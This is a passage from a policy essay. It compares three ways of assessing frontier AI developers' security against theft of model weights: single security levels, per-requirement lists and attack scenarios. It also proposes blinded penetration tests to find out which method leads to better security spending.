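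The list 4, 3, 2 doesn't by itself show which purchase is better, since its lowest number is still the one for suppliers. The developer also needs a target for each requirement, based on estimates like those above. It might set a target of 4 for insiders and only 2 for suppliers if its suppliers have no direct access to the weights. Different estimates would give a different target. If better insider controls reduced the insider risk only from 5 to 2 percent, supplier checks would be the better second purchase, leaving a 13 percent chance of theft instead of 16.

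Scenarios would lead to the same first purchase, because the developer would fail the supplier scenario most often. Later purchases would depend on how the developer had written the scenarios. If every scenario began outside the company, the insider controls would seem to have no value.

### What the alternatives cost

A single level is much easier to compare across developers than a list with a level for each requirement. With seven requirements and four levels for each, there are 16,384 possible lists (4⁷). If one developer has levels 4, 3 and 2 on three of the requirements and another has 3 on all three, neither is ahead on everything, so a minister who wants to know which is safer also has to ask about the attackers.

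Scenarios are even harder to compare, because two developers may imagine different attacks or describe the same one in more or less demanding terms. Anthropic recognises a similar problem with its own approach, since developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate. Developers also can't publish their scenarios in full without telling attackers which attacks they have not prepared for.

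These difficulties matter more when a law depends on the answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. Most of the twelve companies it assessed used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. An inspector could more easily check a promise to install every SL3 measure by a certain date than a promise to make a strong argument.

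A law can combine methods. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest of their options for AI would place developers in tiers by risk, combine fixed rules with required results, and have government testers try to break in. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to give the most security but impose the highest costs on the industry. Under such a law, the tier could determine how much security a developer needs, and the break-in tests could include scenarios that cut across the tiers.

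Scenarios also omit anything their writers didn't imagine. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed its coding agent's source code. Neither leak involved weights, but a set of scenarios that all began with an attacker would have left out both.

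A list of levels can have the same gap if no row covers the weakness. RAND's levels include independent layers of defence, which offer some protection against the unexpected. At SL3, RAND also tells developers to assume that attackers have access or abilities nobody expected. Scenario writers could do the same by starting some tests with the attacker already past one layer, without explaining how.

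A claim such as "safe from criminal syndicates" needs tests by people with a syndicate's resources, including its ability to buy a tool or bribe an employee. A level or a list is not enough evidence by itself, because both mostly record what the developer has installed. If the tests leave out bribery, the developer should say so in the claim.

### Testing the methods on the same sites

Researchers could find out which method leads to better purchases by applying all of them to the same sites. At each site, one team would use a single level, another a list and a third a set of scenarios, and each would recommend how to spend the same budget. The teams would have to commit to their recommendations before anyone tested the site. Zhang proposes a similar commitment for tests of AI models, by analogy with the plans medical researchers register before a trial.

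Skilled testers would then attack copies of each site, with a different recommended purchase in each copy. They should not know which method recommended each purchase or which scenarios the assessors had written. Otherwise, they might try only the attacks that the assessors had imagined. They should be free to buy tools, start from a supplier's account or work with someone playing a dishonest employee.

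Only the sites where the methods disagree would need this expensive testing. If a single level and a list recommended the same purchase at 19 sites out of 20, a developer could use the single level for most decisions. If they disagreed at six sites and the list's purchase worked better at all six, that would be fairly strong evidence for the list, because two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). A five-to-one result would be much weaker evidence, because equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 percent of the time.

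The researchers should also have two teams independently apply each method to the same site. If the teams usually agreed on the single level but not on the list, an inspector would have trouble enforcing the list, even if it led to better purchases. A developer could then use the list to guide its own spending and report the single level to the government, along with any requirement it doesn't meet.
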